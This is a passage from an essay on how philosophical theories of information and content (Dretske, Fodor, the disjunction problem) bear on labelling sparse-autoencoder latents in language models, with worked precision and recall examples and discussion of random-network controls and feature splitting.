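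Dretske has three reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that an object is red and 0.91 probable that it is round would carry both pieces of information. Yet it might not carry the information that the object is red and round, because the probability of both together could be as low as 0.82. A lower threshold would also break what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a probability of 0.91 at each step, the probability of A given C can drop below 0.9, so C might not carry the information that A even though each step met the threshold. He also wants to keep information close to knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from those numbers alone that a ball drawn at random is red,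 and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information either.

A probability of 1 must also come from a lawful dependence. If your telephone rings whenever mine does purely by chance, neither ring carries information about the other. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not of the room next door, even when the two are equally warm, because its reading would have been different only if its own room had been at a different temperature. Dretske calls such relations "counterfactual supporting". He also imagines a world in which all spheres happen to be plastic, where a brain state could carry the information that an object is spherical but not that it is plastic. Similarly, if every passage about the bridge in some corpus happened to come from a travel website, a feature could carry information about a passage's subject but not its source.

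Requiring a law rules out properties that occur together by coincidence, but not those that must occur together. As Dretske points out, whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Likewise, a feature that carries the information that something is the Golden Gate Bridge also carries the information that it is a suspension bridge. On this definition, a feature therefore never carries just one piece of information.

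The feature in the invented corpus fails Dretske's test because 0.75 is less than 1. It might pass if only strong activity counted as the signal, though even then the Arabic-script latent fell just short of 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thought that requiring a probability of 1 was a mistake, though not a fatal one. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), objects that hardly any real signal would qualify. A ringing doorbell doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away. Dretske answered some such cases by saying that one may take certain background conditions for granted, such as sound wiring in the doorbell. In 1988 he also relaxed the demand for a law, accepting any condition that explains why a correlation persists, but he still required the correlation to be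 perfect.

Scarantino proposes that a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, given some background data. He separates how probable the signal makes the state from how much it raises that probability, and measures the increase as

log₂( P(s is F | r) / P(s is F) )

with the background data left out of the notation. In the invented corpus this comes to log₂(0.75 / 0.0001), about 12.9 bits, where a perfect detector would reach 13.3. This describes real features far better than an all-or-nothing test does. The drawback is the one that mutual information has: a feature carries this kind of information about far too many things for it to settle what the feature represents.

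### Fodor's law

Jerry Fodor tried to base a theory of meaning, and not only of information, on lawful relations of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, all such theories share the idea that a symbol in the mind means *dog* because dogs cause it to occur. In Fodor's basic formula, a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that instances of the property cause occurrences of the symbol. (Philosophers call these occurrences "tokenings", which are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) Another essay called *Causal Theories of Mental Content* quotes his example of the colour red. In some circumstances, the presence of something red controls whether the mental symbol "red" occurs, and Fodor finds it plausible that the symbol expresses red because red things cause it in those circumstances.

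The formula refers to a law, so a symbol's meaning depends on what would cause it, not on how often anything has caused it. A feature could therefore represent something absent from every text that researchers have run through the model.

Dretske asks whether the property must be present when the signal is, and the nearest measure of that in a corpus is precision. Fodor asks whether the property causes the symbol, which is closer to recall. The invented feature does better by Fodor's standard. A law that bridge passages activate the feature could still hold despite the ten passages the feature missed, because the law need only hold in suitable circumstances. The 30 extra passages don't contradict the law either, because it doesn't imply that nothing else activates the feature.

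That tolerance creates a problem if passages about Alcatraz also activate the feature in an equally lawful way, because the formula then seems to make the feature mean both. Fodor knew this and added a condition, asymmetric dependence, to determine which of several laws fixes the meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the same difficulty against machine-learning research that infers what models represent from patterns of covariation. An internal state can covary with distant objects, nearby causes, background conditions and whatever leads the system into error, and the covariation alone does not show which of these it represents.

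### What the law is about

A language model with fixed weights computes the activity of every feature from the tokens alone, so the same tokens produce the same activity each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A chatbot's answers vary because a program then picks the next token at random from the likely ones.

Philosophers who write about minds can't assume that a mental symbol is always set off by sensory input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists LSD, electrodes, a brain tumour and quantum fluctuations among the things that might set off a mental symbol for dogs. None of these has a counterpart in an ordinary run of a language model, where a feature is active only because something in the tokens made it active. This is as true of the 30 stray passages as of the 90 good ones, so learning that the input caused a feature's activity is uninformative.

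In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a conception of representation, common in computer science, on which representation is just causation or dependence of this kind. Any non-constant function of some data represents that data. They find this conception useful for many purposes but note that it barely constrains what is represented. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or texture, and on this conception it represents all three.

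In a sense, the law for each feature is already known, because the weights define a function that holds for every possible input. But that function is expressed only in terms of tokens and numbers. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is a guess that a much simpler generalisation about the subject matter of passages is also true. Nobody can confirm this guess by testing every passage, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁰ passages of 32 tokens.

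The correlation between subject and feature therefore depends on which tokens people tend to use when they write about the bridge and on which tokens activate the feature, as determined by the weights. Writing habits may vary between corpora even though the weights stay the same.

This also limits minimal pairs, because no edit can change the subject of a passage without changing any of its words. Researchers can address this by making several edits with different side effects. For example, they can replace the name of the bridge in the sentence "We photographed the Golden Gate Bridge at dawn". The table shows whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent should stay active under each of the four labels that fit most observations of it.

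| Replacement | The bridge | The bridge's name | San Francisco landmarks | Large suspension bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcatraz | no | no | yes | no |
| the Brooklyn Bridge | no | no | no | yes |
| the long orange bridge from San Francisco to Marin County | yes | no | yes | yes |
| the Golden Gate Bridge Café in Leeds | no | yes | no | no |

No two columns are the same, so in principle these four edits can separate the labels. In practice, activity comes in degrees. Latent 31164353 also responds to other San Francisco landmarks, but more weakly, so someone has to decide how weak a response counts as a "no". The feature might also fit none of the columns. If it stayed active for both the description and the café, for example, that would suggest a label that covers both the bridge and its name. Results on one sentence establish a causal relation only in that sentence. To support a law,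 the pattern has to recur in quite different kinds of sentences.

Few published labels have undergone a comparable test. Most are based on examples in which the property and the feature's activity occur together, and such examples are surprisingly easy to find.

### Matches that come from searching

Researchers usually search through many features for the one that best fits a property, and in a large search some features can fit by chance. Suppose someone has 20 texts, ten about deception and ten about other things, and searches an SAE with 34 million latents for one that is active on exactly the ten about deception. If each latent were independently active or silent on each text with equal probability, the chance that a given latent matched perfectly would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, and the search would still find around 32 perfect matches. With twice as many texts, the expected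 number would fall to 0.00003. Real latents are silent most of the time, so the real numbers would be different, but chance matches can arise in the same way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this error in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used standard methods to look for activity that predicted the emotional content. They found some, because they made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for it. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the random network's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the conventional significance level. A correction for multiple comparisons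 would remove these correlations. It is harder to deal with effects that are well above chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network, so the paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the model too.

Probes raise a related problem. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activation vectors. High accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than how the model organises its activity. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which researchers assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels from the same vectors. The labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. The evidence about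 the model is how much better the probe does on the real property than on the random labels.

Even a wide margin shows only that the property can be decoded. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with findings about human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

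Larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied this in comparisons between whole networks. They were responding to a claim that large models of very different kinds are converging on the same representation of the world. Many measures of similarity build on the covariances between the entries of one network's vectors and the entries of another's. For two sets of unrelated, standardised random vectors, with d₁ and d₂ entries and n inputs, the squares of these covariances add up on average to

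d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

and not to zero. Doubling the width of both networks quadruples this sum. Normalising the measure reduces the effect, but the false similarity still grows with the ratio of width to sample size. Deeper networks add to it, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which input goes with which vector in one of the networks and recomputing the score, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared, but inputs that were close neighbours in one network were still close neighbours in another more often than chance would predict. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*,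 argue that the measures test different grades of agreement, and that neighbour overlap is close to the weakest.

Landau and Keren conclude from the result that accidental correlations between a model's activations and the properties researchers look for become more common as models grow. That goes further than the proofs, which concern the similarity of two networks, not the match between a feature and a property. The imagined search through 34 million latents suggests that something similar is true of features, but for the simpler reason that there are more of them to search.

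### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the usual labelling procedure on untrained language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on copies with randomised weights, and on the models before training began. As a control, they also replaced each token's vector in the trained models with new random noise every time the token appeared. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

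For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while those of the noise control were close to chance. The random versions predict text very poorly, but someone who saw only the scores would have had little reason to suspect this.

The examples help explain the result. One latent in an untrained model was active on the word "papers". Its label described written documents, "such as academic papers", but its strongest examples included abrasive papers coated with alumina and the papers that a driver should carry. Another was active on "trainers". Its label first described people who train others, but its examples included tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and a latent can detect that vector. The explainer then receives passages that share a word and writes a plausible description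 of its meaning.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase, so most latents were active on only one or a few tokens. The researchers suggest that the sparse structure SAEs look for may already exist in language and be preserved by random layers, or that random layers may create some of it. Experiments on toy data gave some support to both ideas.

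Some experiments did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap for their smallest models than for their largest. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their explanation is that a word's rarity is related to its meaning, whereas an important pattern on a chessboard need not be rare. They conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models.

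In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version, fixed the encoder in another, and in a third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for their labels and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single latents match known concepts. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the third version still left plenty of room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some direction at right angles to the start. But the researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data whose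 true directions they knew. When those directions differed in how often they were active, as they do in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them while accounting for 71% of the variance.

As far as its examples show, the word "papers" causes the "papers" latent to activate, and would do so in sentences that nobody has written. The latent thus seems to have a lawful relation to the word rather than a coincidental one. Under Fodor's basic formula it would express the word, even though the network can make no sensible use of it. The permissive conception described by Baker and colleagues accepts this result, but one can also require more than lawful covariation. In Heap and colleagues' study, only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that fitted.

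## How the range of inputs examined changes a feature's meaning

A feature's label can hold for one range of inputs and fail for another, just as water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at a lower temperature on a high mountain. For example, a feature might respond only to the Golden Gate Bridge across all possible travel articles, but respond to every suspension bridge in engineering reports. A researcher who examined only travel articles would label it differently from one who examined both kinds of text.

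### Narrow and wide scope

A relation between a property and a feature has narrow scope if it holds for few kinds of input, and wide scope if it holds for many. Inputs can differ in wording, subject, genre or language, and some models take images as well as text.

The scope of a claim about a feature is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. Reading another million travel articles would give better evidence that the feature responds to the bridge in travel articles, but the claim would still cover only travel articles. Causal claims can have narrow scope too. Replacing the Golden Gate Bridge with the Brooklyn Bridge might deactivate the feature in a travel article but have no effect on it in an engineering report.

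These terms are not standard for causal or lawful relations. The online essay *elementary condensation* uses "scope" in a related sense, to mean the set of tokens with which a feature is correlated. If a feature encodes the topic of a three-token text, and each token reflects that topic, its scope is all three tokens. Scope in this sense measures how much of one text a feature is about, not how many kinds of text a relation covers. Philosophers also distinguish narrow from wide content, but they mean something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that does not depend on an individual's environment.

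### Adding engineering texts to the count

In the invented corpus of a million passages, the feature was active on 90 of the 100 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and on 30 others. Suppose we add 10,000 passages from engineering texts. None is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but 500 are about other suspension bridges, and the feature is active on 400 of those and on no other added passages. It is now active on 520 passages, and the share of them that fit the label "Golden Gate Bridge" has fallen from 75% (90 of 120) to about 17% (90 of 520).

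precision = 90 / 520 ≈ 0.17

To compare this with the label "suspension bridges", suppose also that the original million passages included none about any other suspension bridge.

| Label | Precision, original corpus | Recall, original corpus | Precision, enlarged corpus | Recall, enlarged corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Suspension bridges | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

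The two labels score the same on the original corpus because the Golden Gate is the only suspension bridge in it. Adding 10,000 passages of a different kind makes the broader label fit much better than the narrower one, although the feature has not changed. A million more passages like the original ones would not have separated the labels.

The result would be harder to interpret if the original corpus had included 200 passages about other suspension bridges and the feature had been inactive on all of them. The recall of "suspension bridges" would then be 490 / 800, or about 0.61, and neither label would fit well. The feature would track the Golden Gate Bridge in general text and suspension bridges in engineering text, and neither relation would hold across both. A single property, such as a certain way of writing about towers and cables, might explain both relations, but researchers would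 have to edit passages to find it.

Templeton and colleagues revised their label for one latent, which they came to call "errors in code", as they tested it on more kinds of input. Besides misspelled variables and division by zero, it was also active on array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and provably false assertions such as 1 == 2. The researchers did not claim that it covers every error in code, and they suspected that other latents cover other kinds.

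Researchers examine few labels this closely. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

### One neuron on four collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how examining only one kind of text can mislead researchers about a feature's meaning. The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer gives a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and the team treated each entry as a neuron.

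The sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a clear label within each dataset, but a different label for each one. In the Quora questions, these sentences asked what a song means. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates, including a sentence about the Battle of Britain and another about plans for a football stadium. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

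To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences and, as a control, in sets of ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same as neurons.

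Part of the explanation is that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one collection may therefore be unrelated to those furthest along it in another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction is unrelated to what they share. The annotators' eagerness to find patterns also contributed, since some found them far more often than others.

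Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. With a global concept, sentences about it become more common as one moves along some direction, wherever one starts. With a dataset-level concept, this happens only in the region that one dataset's sentences occupy. With a local concept, sentences about it form a cluster, but no direction leads towards more of them. The top-activating sentences can look equally alike in all three cases.

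The researchers also tested for global concepts without relying on top sentences. They divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activity and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. In any single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four. If the collections were independent, chance would produce a trend in all four for about one pair in 13 million, so some relations in BERT do have wide scope, mostly ones that involve common words such as "can", "is" and "that". But over nine in ten of the relations visible in one collection did not extend to all four.

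This is weaker evidence about latents than about neurons. SAE training selects latents that are active on few inputs, whereas there is little reason to expect single entries in BERT's sentence vector to mean anything, as the result for random directions confirms. Later researchers have also chosen their text more carefully. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, a corpus made up of many smaller collections. Every set of top examples came from at least two of these collections. A pattern that holds across collections is better evidence for a label, but the illusion could recur for a neuron that is most active in only one kind of text.

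### Strong and weak activity

Researchers can also narrow the range of inputs within a corpus by considering only those that strongly activate a feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge" for latent 31164353 because it fits only when the latent's activity is very high. The critique estimates, by eye from a graph, that this is under 10% of the cases in which the latent is active. By Anthropic's own grading, the typical text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge.

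One reply in the discussion of that critique was that strong activations should count for more. On this proposal, the measure of fit is not the share of active passages that fit the label but the share of total activity:

weighted precision = Σ f(x) over passages that fit the label / Σ f(x) over all passages

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose that in the enlarged corpus the invented feature has an activity of 10 on each of the 90 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and 1 on each of the other 430 passages. The ordinary precision of "Golden Gate Bridge" is 0.17, but the weighted precision is 900 / 1,330, or about 0.68. If only activity above 5 counts, the precision is 1.

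The argument for weighting is that strong activity has more influence on what the model does next. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activity. They think strong activity also matters more than weak activity in larger models, but say they have no watertight argument for this. Templeton and colleagues add that setting very weak activations to zero can make latents fit their labels better without making the reconstruction much worse.

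Removing weak activity still affects the model's predictions, though less than removing strong activity does, according to the same reply. The threshold also matters when a latent is used as an alarm. The critique's example is a system that shuts a model down when the "errors in code" latent is active. With a low threshold, the system would often respond to text that contains no error, and with a high one it would miss some errors. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a reasonable label for the strong activity of latent 31164353, but a label for all of its activity would have to be vaguer, perhaps "landmarks and bridges, especially in San Francisco", and might still leave out many of the weakest cases.

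### Testing recall on text that fits the label

The engineering texts lowered the precision of the label "Golden Gate Bridge" by adding passages that activate the feature but don't fit the label. A wider range of text can also lower recall, by adding passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. To measure recall, researchers have to collect or write passages that fit the label, and they have to do this without looking at the feature's activity.

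Researchers at Anthropic looked for text that fitted a latent's label but did not activate the latent, in an experiment described in *Circuits Updates* (2024). For each of the four labels that Templeton and colleagues had graded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text and rated from 0 to 10 how relevant the label was to each snippet. Too few snippets concerned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent. The latents labelled "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "tourist attractions" did not activate on most of the snippets that fitted their labels, even highly relevant ones. For example, the brain-science latent did not activate on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres after injury, nor the tourist-attraction latent on a description of Angkor Wat.

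Other latents were active on more of the relevant snippets, but some fitted the label less well. The latent active on the most brain-science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not these involved brains. The researchers suggest that a family of latents may represent a broad topic together, each responding to part of it, though they could not explain every clear case this way.

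Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents on newly generated text. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, without any label, and asked for ten more like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these ten that activate it. They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Chance explains few of these cases, because a latent that responded to 90% of such texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten independent texts less than 0.2% of the time.

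To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of control passages that did activate the latent. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the latents rather than to poor imitation.

Most latents nevertheless did well in this study. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. These averages may overstate the sensitivity of latents overall, because the researchers excluded latents that were rarely active or needed a long stretch of context. This removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

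Tian and colleagues found high sensitivity, whereas Anthropic found latents that failed to activate on relevant snippets. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and they also examined different ranges of text. Anthropic's researchers looked for anything that fitted a broad label, while Tian and colleagues stayed close to passages known to activate the latent. A latent can respond reliably to text like its examples and still fail to respond to most of the topic its label names. In preliminary tests, Tian and colleagues also gave the writing model an automatically generated label along with the examples, and the new texts activated the latents less often. They attribute this to labels that were too general.

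### How larger autoencoders split latents

The breadth of a latent depends partly on the size of the SAE, because one latent in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The next had three, and the largest had many more.

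Two of the three latents in the middle SAE were easy to understand, since one activated more on letters in base64 strings and the other more on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Distinguishing letters from digits is useful to the model because the tokenizer usually combines two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to precede another digit. The digit latent therefore made digits less likely as the next token than the letter latent did.

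An SAE's training loss can favour specific latents even when the model uses general directions. Suppose a model represents a red triangle by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for red and one for triangles. An SAE with a latent for each must activate both, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one latent for red triangles can reconstruct the same vector, whose length is √2, at a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.4λ. Four colours and three shapes require 7 separate latents or 12 combined ones. A small SAE may have too few latents for the combinations, while a large one can reduce its loss by learning them, even though the model's directions are the same in both cases.

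*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes and finds that some latents in a larger SAE combine several from a smaller one. It also describes a meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, which breaks latents down into more general parts. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, has parts for Germany and for famous people. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that some of their latents merged while others split, so the latents did not form a simple tree in which each broad latent divides into narrower ones.

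Splitting can also leave a broad latent inactive on some inputs it should cover. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work on feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics does not activate on algebra because a more specific latent for algebra activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one latent is active than when two are. The general latent's activity then fits "mathematics other than algebra" better than "mathematics", but only because this SAE happens to have a latent for algebra. Absorption may be one reason why sensitivity falls as SAEs grow.

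The base64 latent in the small SAE and the digit latent in the larger one are active on different inputs, so "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be correct, each for its own latent. These examples therefore don't show that a single latent has several contents. The difficulty arises when we treat latents as estimates of the features the model uses, because SAEs of different sizes then give different estimates. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which an SAE of unlimited size would find, and that smaller SAEs summarise it. If so, a broad label describes a group of features. But the red triangle example shows that enlarging an SAE can also move its latents further from the directions the model uses.

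Searching for one correct label assumes that each variable a model represents has a single meaning, which *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the monosemanticity assumption. This assumption could be true even though no size of SAE reveals the right variables. If it is false, researchers may have to specify the level of detail at which they are describing the model before they can ask what a feature represents.

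### Which inputs should count

If a feature gets its content from a lawful relation to a property, we have to specify the inputs over which the law must hold. Fodor's account leaves room for this, because it requires red things to cause the symbol "red" only in some circumstances. If one relation holds across all the text in the enlarged corpus, it is plausible that the feature represented suspension bridges all along and that adding the engineering texts changed our evidence rather than the feature's meaning. This is less plausible if the feature does not activate on other suspension bridges outside engineering texts, because it then has two narrow relations, and we need a reason to treat either one as its meaning.

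*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that latents derive their meaning from the causal chains they take part in, which run from the tokens of a prompt to the prediction of the next token. Different prompts set off different chains, so assigning meaning this way still requires examining a range of prompts.

The model's training data is an obvious choice for the range of inputs. Training adjusted the weights to predict that text, so whatever use the model makes of a feature developed there. This range also stays the same when the model gets new users. However, developers seldom publish the full training data, and it can't be used to tell apart properties that always occurred together in it. For example, if every training passage about the Golden Gate Bridge also named it, the data could not show whether a feature represents the bridge or its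 name. For latents, another possible range is the data used to train the SAE. A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an SAE that was trained on a chess-fine-tuned model using only chess data, and whose latents were all about chess.

For practical purposes, deployment data (the text that users and other programs send to the model) matters more. Someone who relies on a deception latent as an alarm needs to know its precision and recall on that text, not on old web pages. But deployment data is a poor standard for a feature's content. If a travel company and an engineering firm used identical copies of a model, the same feature could mean "Golden Gate Bridge" in one copy and "suspension bridge" in the other. Its meaning could also change overnight because a different customer signed up. It is more natural to say that the content stays the same and the label's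 usefulness varies between customers.

Taking all possible strings as the range would avoid an arbitrary choice and cover strange text written deliberately by attackers, but almost all strings are gibberish. Of the roughly 10¹⁵⁰ possible passages of 32 tokens, only 10⁶⁴ would make sense even if a writer had 100 sensible choices for every token. If a feature were active on just one gibberish string in 10²⁰, it would be active on about 10¹³⁰ of them. Any ordinary label would then have a precision of practically zero, even for a feature that responded perfectly to the Golden Gate Bridge in every meaningful text.

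A more modest aim is to prove something about all the inputs close to a given sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first measured how much paraphrasing changes which 20 latents are most active. When they replaced one word with a synonym, about 11 of the 20 remained for GPT-2's SAE and 17 or 18 for Gemma 2 2B's, on average across layers. When a language model rewrote the sentence more freely, about 5 remained for GPT-2 and 14 for Gemma.

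Such tests can show that a paraphrase changes the active latents, but not that no other paraphrase would change them more. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff define a region H of the model's vector space that contains the activation vectors for the sentence and its variants with synonyms. A verification program then looks for the smallest δ for which it can prove that

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

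where SAE(h) is the reconstruction of h, and the expression on the left is the largest difference in any single entry. This covers infinitely many vectors, including some that no text would produce. Retraining one of GPT-2's SAEs with this test in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, the method could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 most active latents would stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

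More latents may stay in the top 20 than the two or three the method can prove, and a latent that drops out can remain active. Some of the instability also comes from the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes for labels that hold over all inputs. Each guarantee covers only one layer and inputs close to one sentence, and it concerns which latents are active, not whether their labels are correct. The verification programs cannot yet handle a whole model at once.

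Bricken and colleagues recommend a range between the training data and all possible strings, namely diverse text that includes unusual examples written to test a label. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) draws a related distinction for explanations of models in general. Checking an explanation on natural or task-relevant data shows whether it agrees with what the model ordinarily does, while checking it on data from interventions shows whether it gets the causes right. Diverse meaningful text seems the best available standard for content, because it can separate properties that occur together in training and does not depend on who is using the model. However, nobody has a principled way to decide which kinds of text to include or how much each should count. Researchers can at least report results for each kind separately. In the invented example, the pooled precision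 of 0.17 hides the fact that the feature has a precision of 0.75 for the Golden Gate Bridge in general text and is active only on other suspension bridges in engineering text.

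## When a feature responds to the wrong thing

A latent labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" is sometimes active on text about Alcatraz. Either this activity is an error, or the latent represents something broader than its label. Precision and recall cannot show which explanation is right, because researchers calculate both against a label they have already chosen.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. Suppose a person has a mental state that occurs when they see a horse clearly, and one night a cow outside the window causes the same state. We would normally say that the person mistook the cow for a horse. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "horse or cow at night", so the person made no mistake. The same argument applies to any other apparent error, since each new cause can be added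 to the state's meaning.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, applies the problem to neural networks. Its two speakers, John and Steve, imagine an image generator with an activation vector for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the generator cleans it up as if it showed a horse. A researcher who listed the inputs that activate the vector would find horses and cows at night, and might call the vector polysemantic. John suggests that some apparent polysemanticity is the network making a mistake. But a neuron can also respond to two unrelated kinds of input without being mistaken about either, as in the example from Bricken and colleagues, where training favoured such a neuron. A list of activating inputs could look the same in both cases.

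A feature can respond to something outside its meaning without this being an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs when no dog is present, but doesn't give them a false belief. Similarly, the bridge latent might be active on a question about Joseph Strauss, the bridge's chief engineer, because the bridge is relevant to the answer. A theory of content has to explain why the latent's meaning doesn't include questions about Strauss, even though its response to them is not a mistake.

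### Error as bad prediction

One reader of the dialogue replied that predictions can be right or wrong, but concepts can't. If the observer expects that a torch shone on the animal is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black and white patches, the observer's state may mean exactly "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong, and anyone can check this.

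This proposal suits language models because their predictions are explicit. A researcher can record the model's loss L on the next token, then set the latent to zero and record the new loss L₀. The difference

benefit = L₀ − L

is positive if the latent's activity improved the prediction and negative if it made it worse. One negative result proves little, because a sensible prediction can still turn out wrong. But if a "horse" latent is regularly active on descriptions of dark cows, and the average benefit on those descriptions is negative, it is reasonable to call the activity a mistake.

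The benefit is a poor guide in some cases, though. As Steve says in the dialogue, a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the text well. If a narrator mistakes a cow for a horse, an active "horse" latent will help predict the narrator's next words. Later layers can also correct an error before it affects the prediction. And the benefit does not show what a latent represents, since a latent for bridges and one for landmarks could improve the same predictions equally.

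### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution is that errors depend on correct responses, but correct responses do not depend on errors. Cows at night cause the "horse" state only because horses cause it and cows at night look like horses. If horses stopped causing the state, the cows would stop too. But someone who learned to recognise cows in the dark would still respond to horses. In the version that *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives, a state means X if it meets three conditions:

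1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
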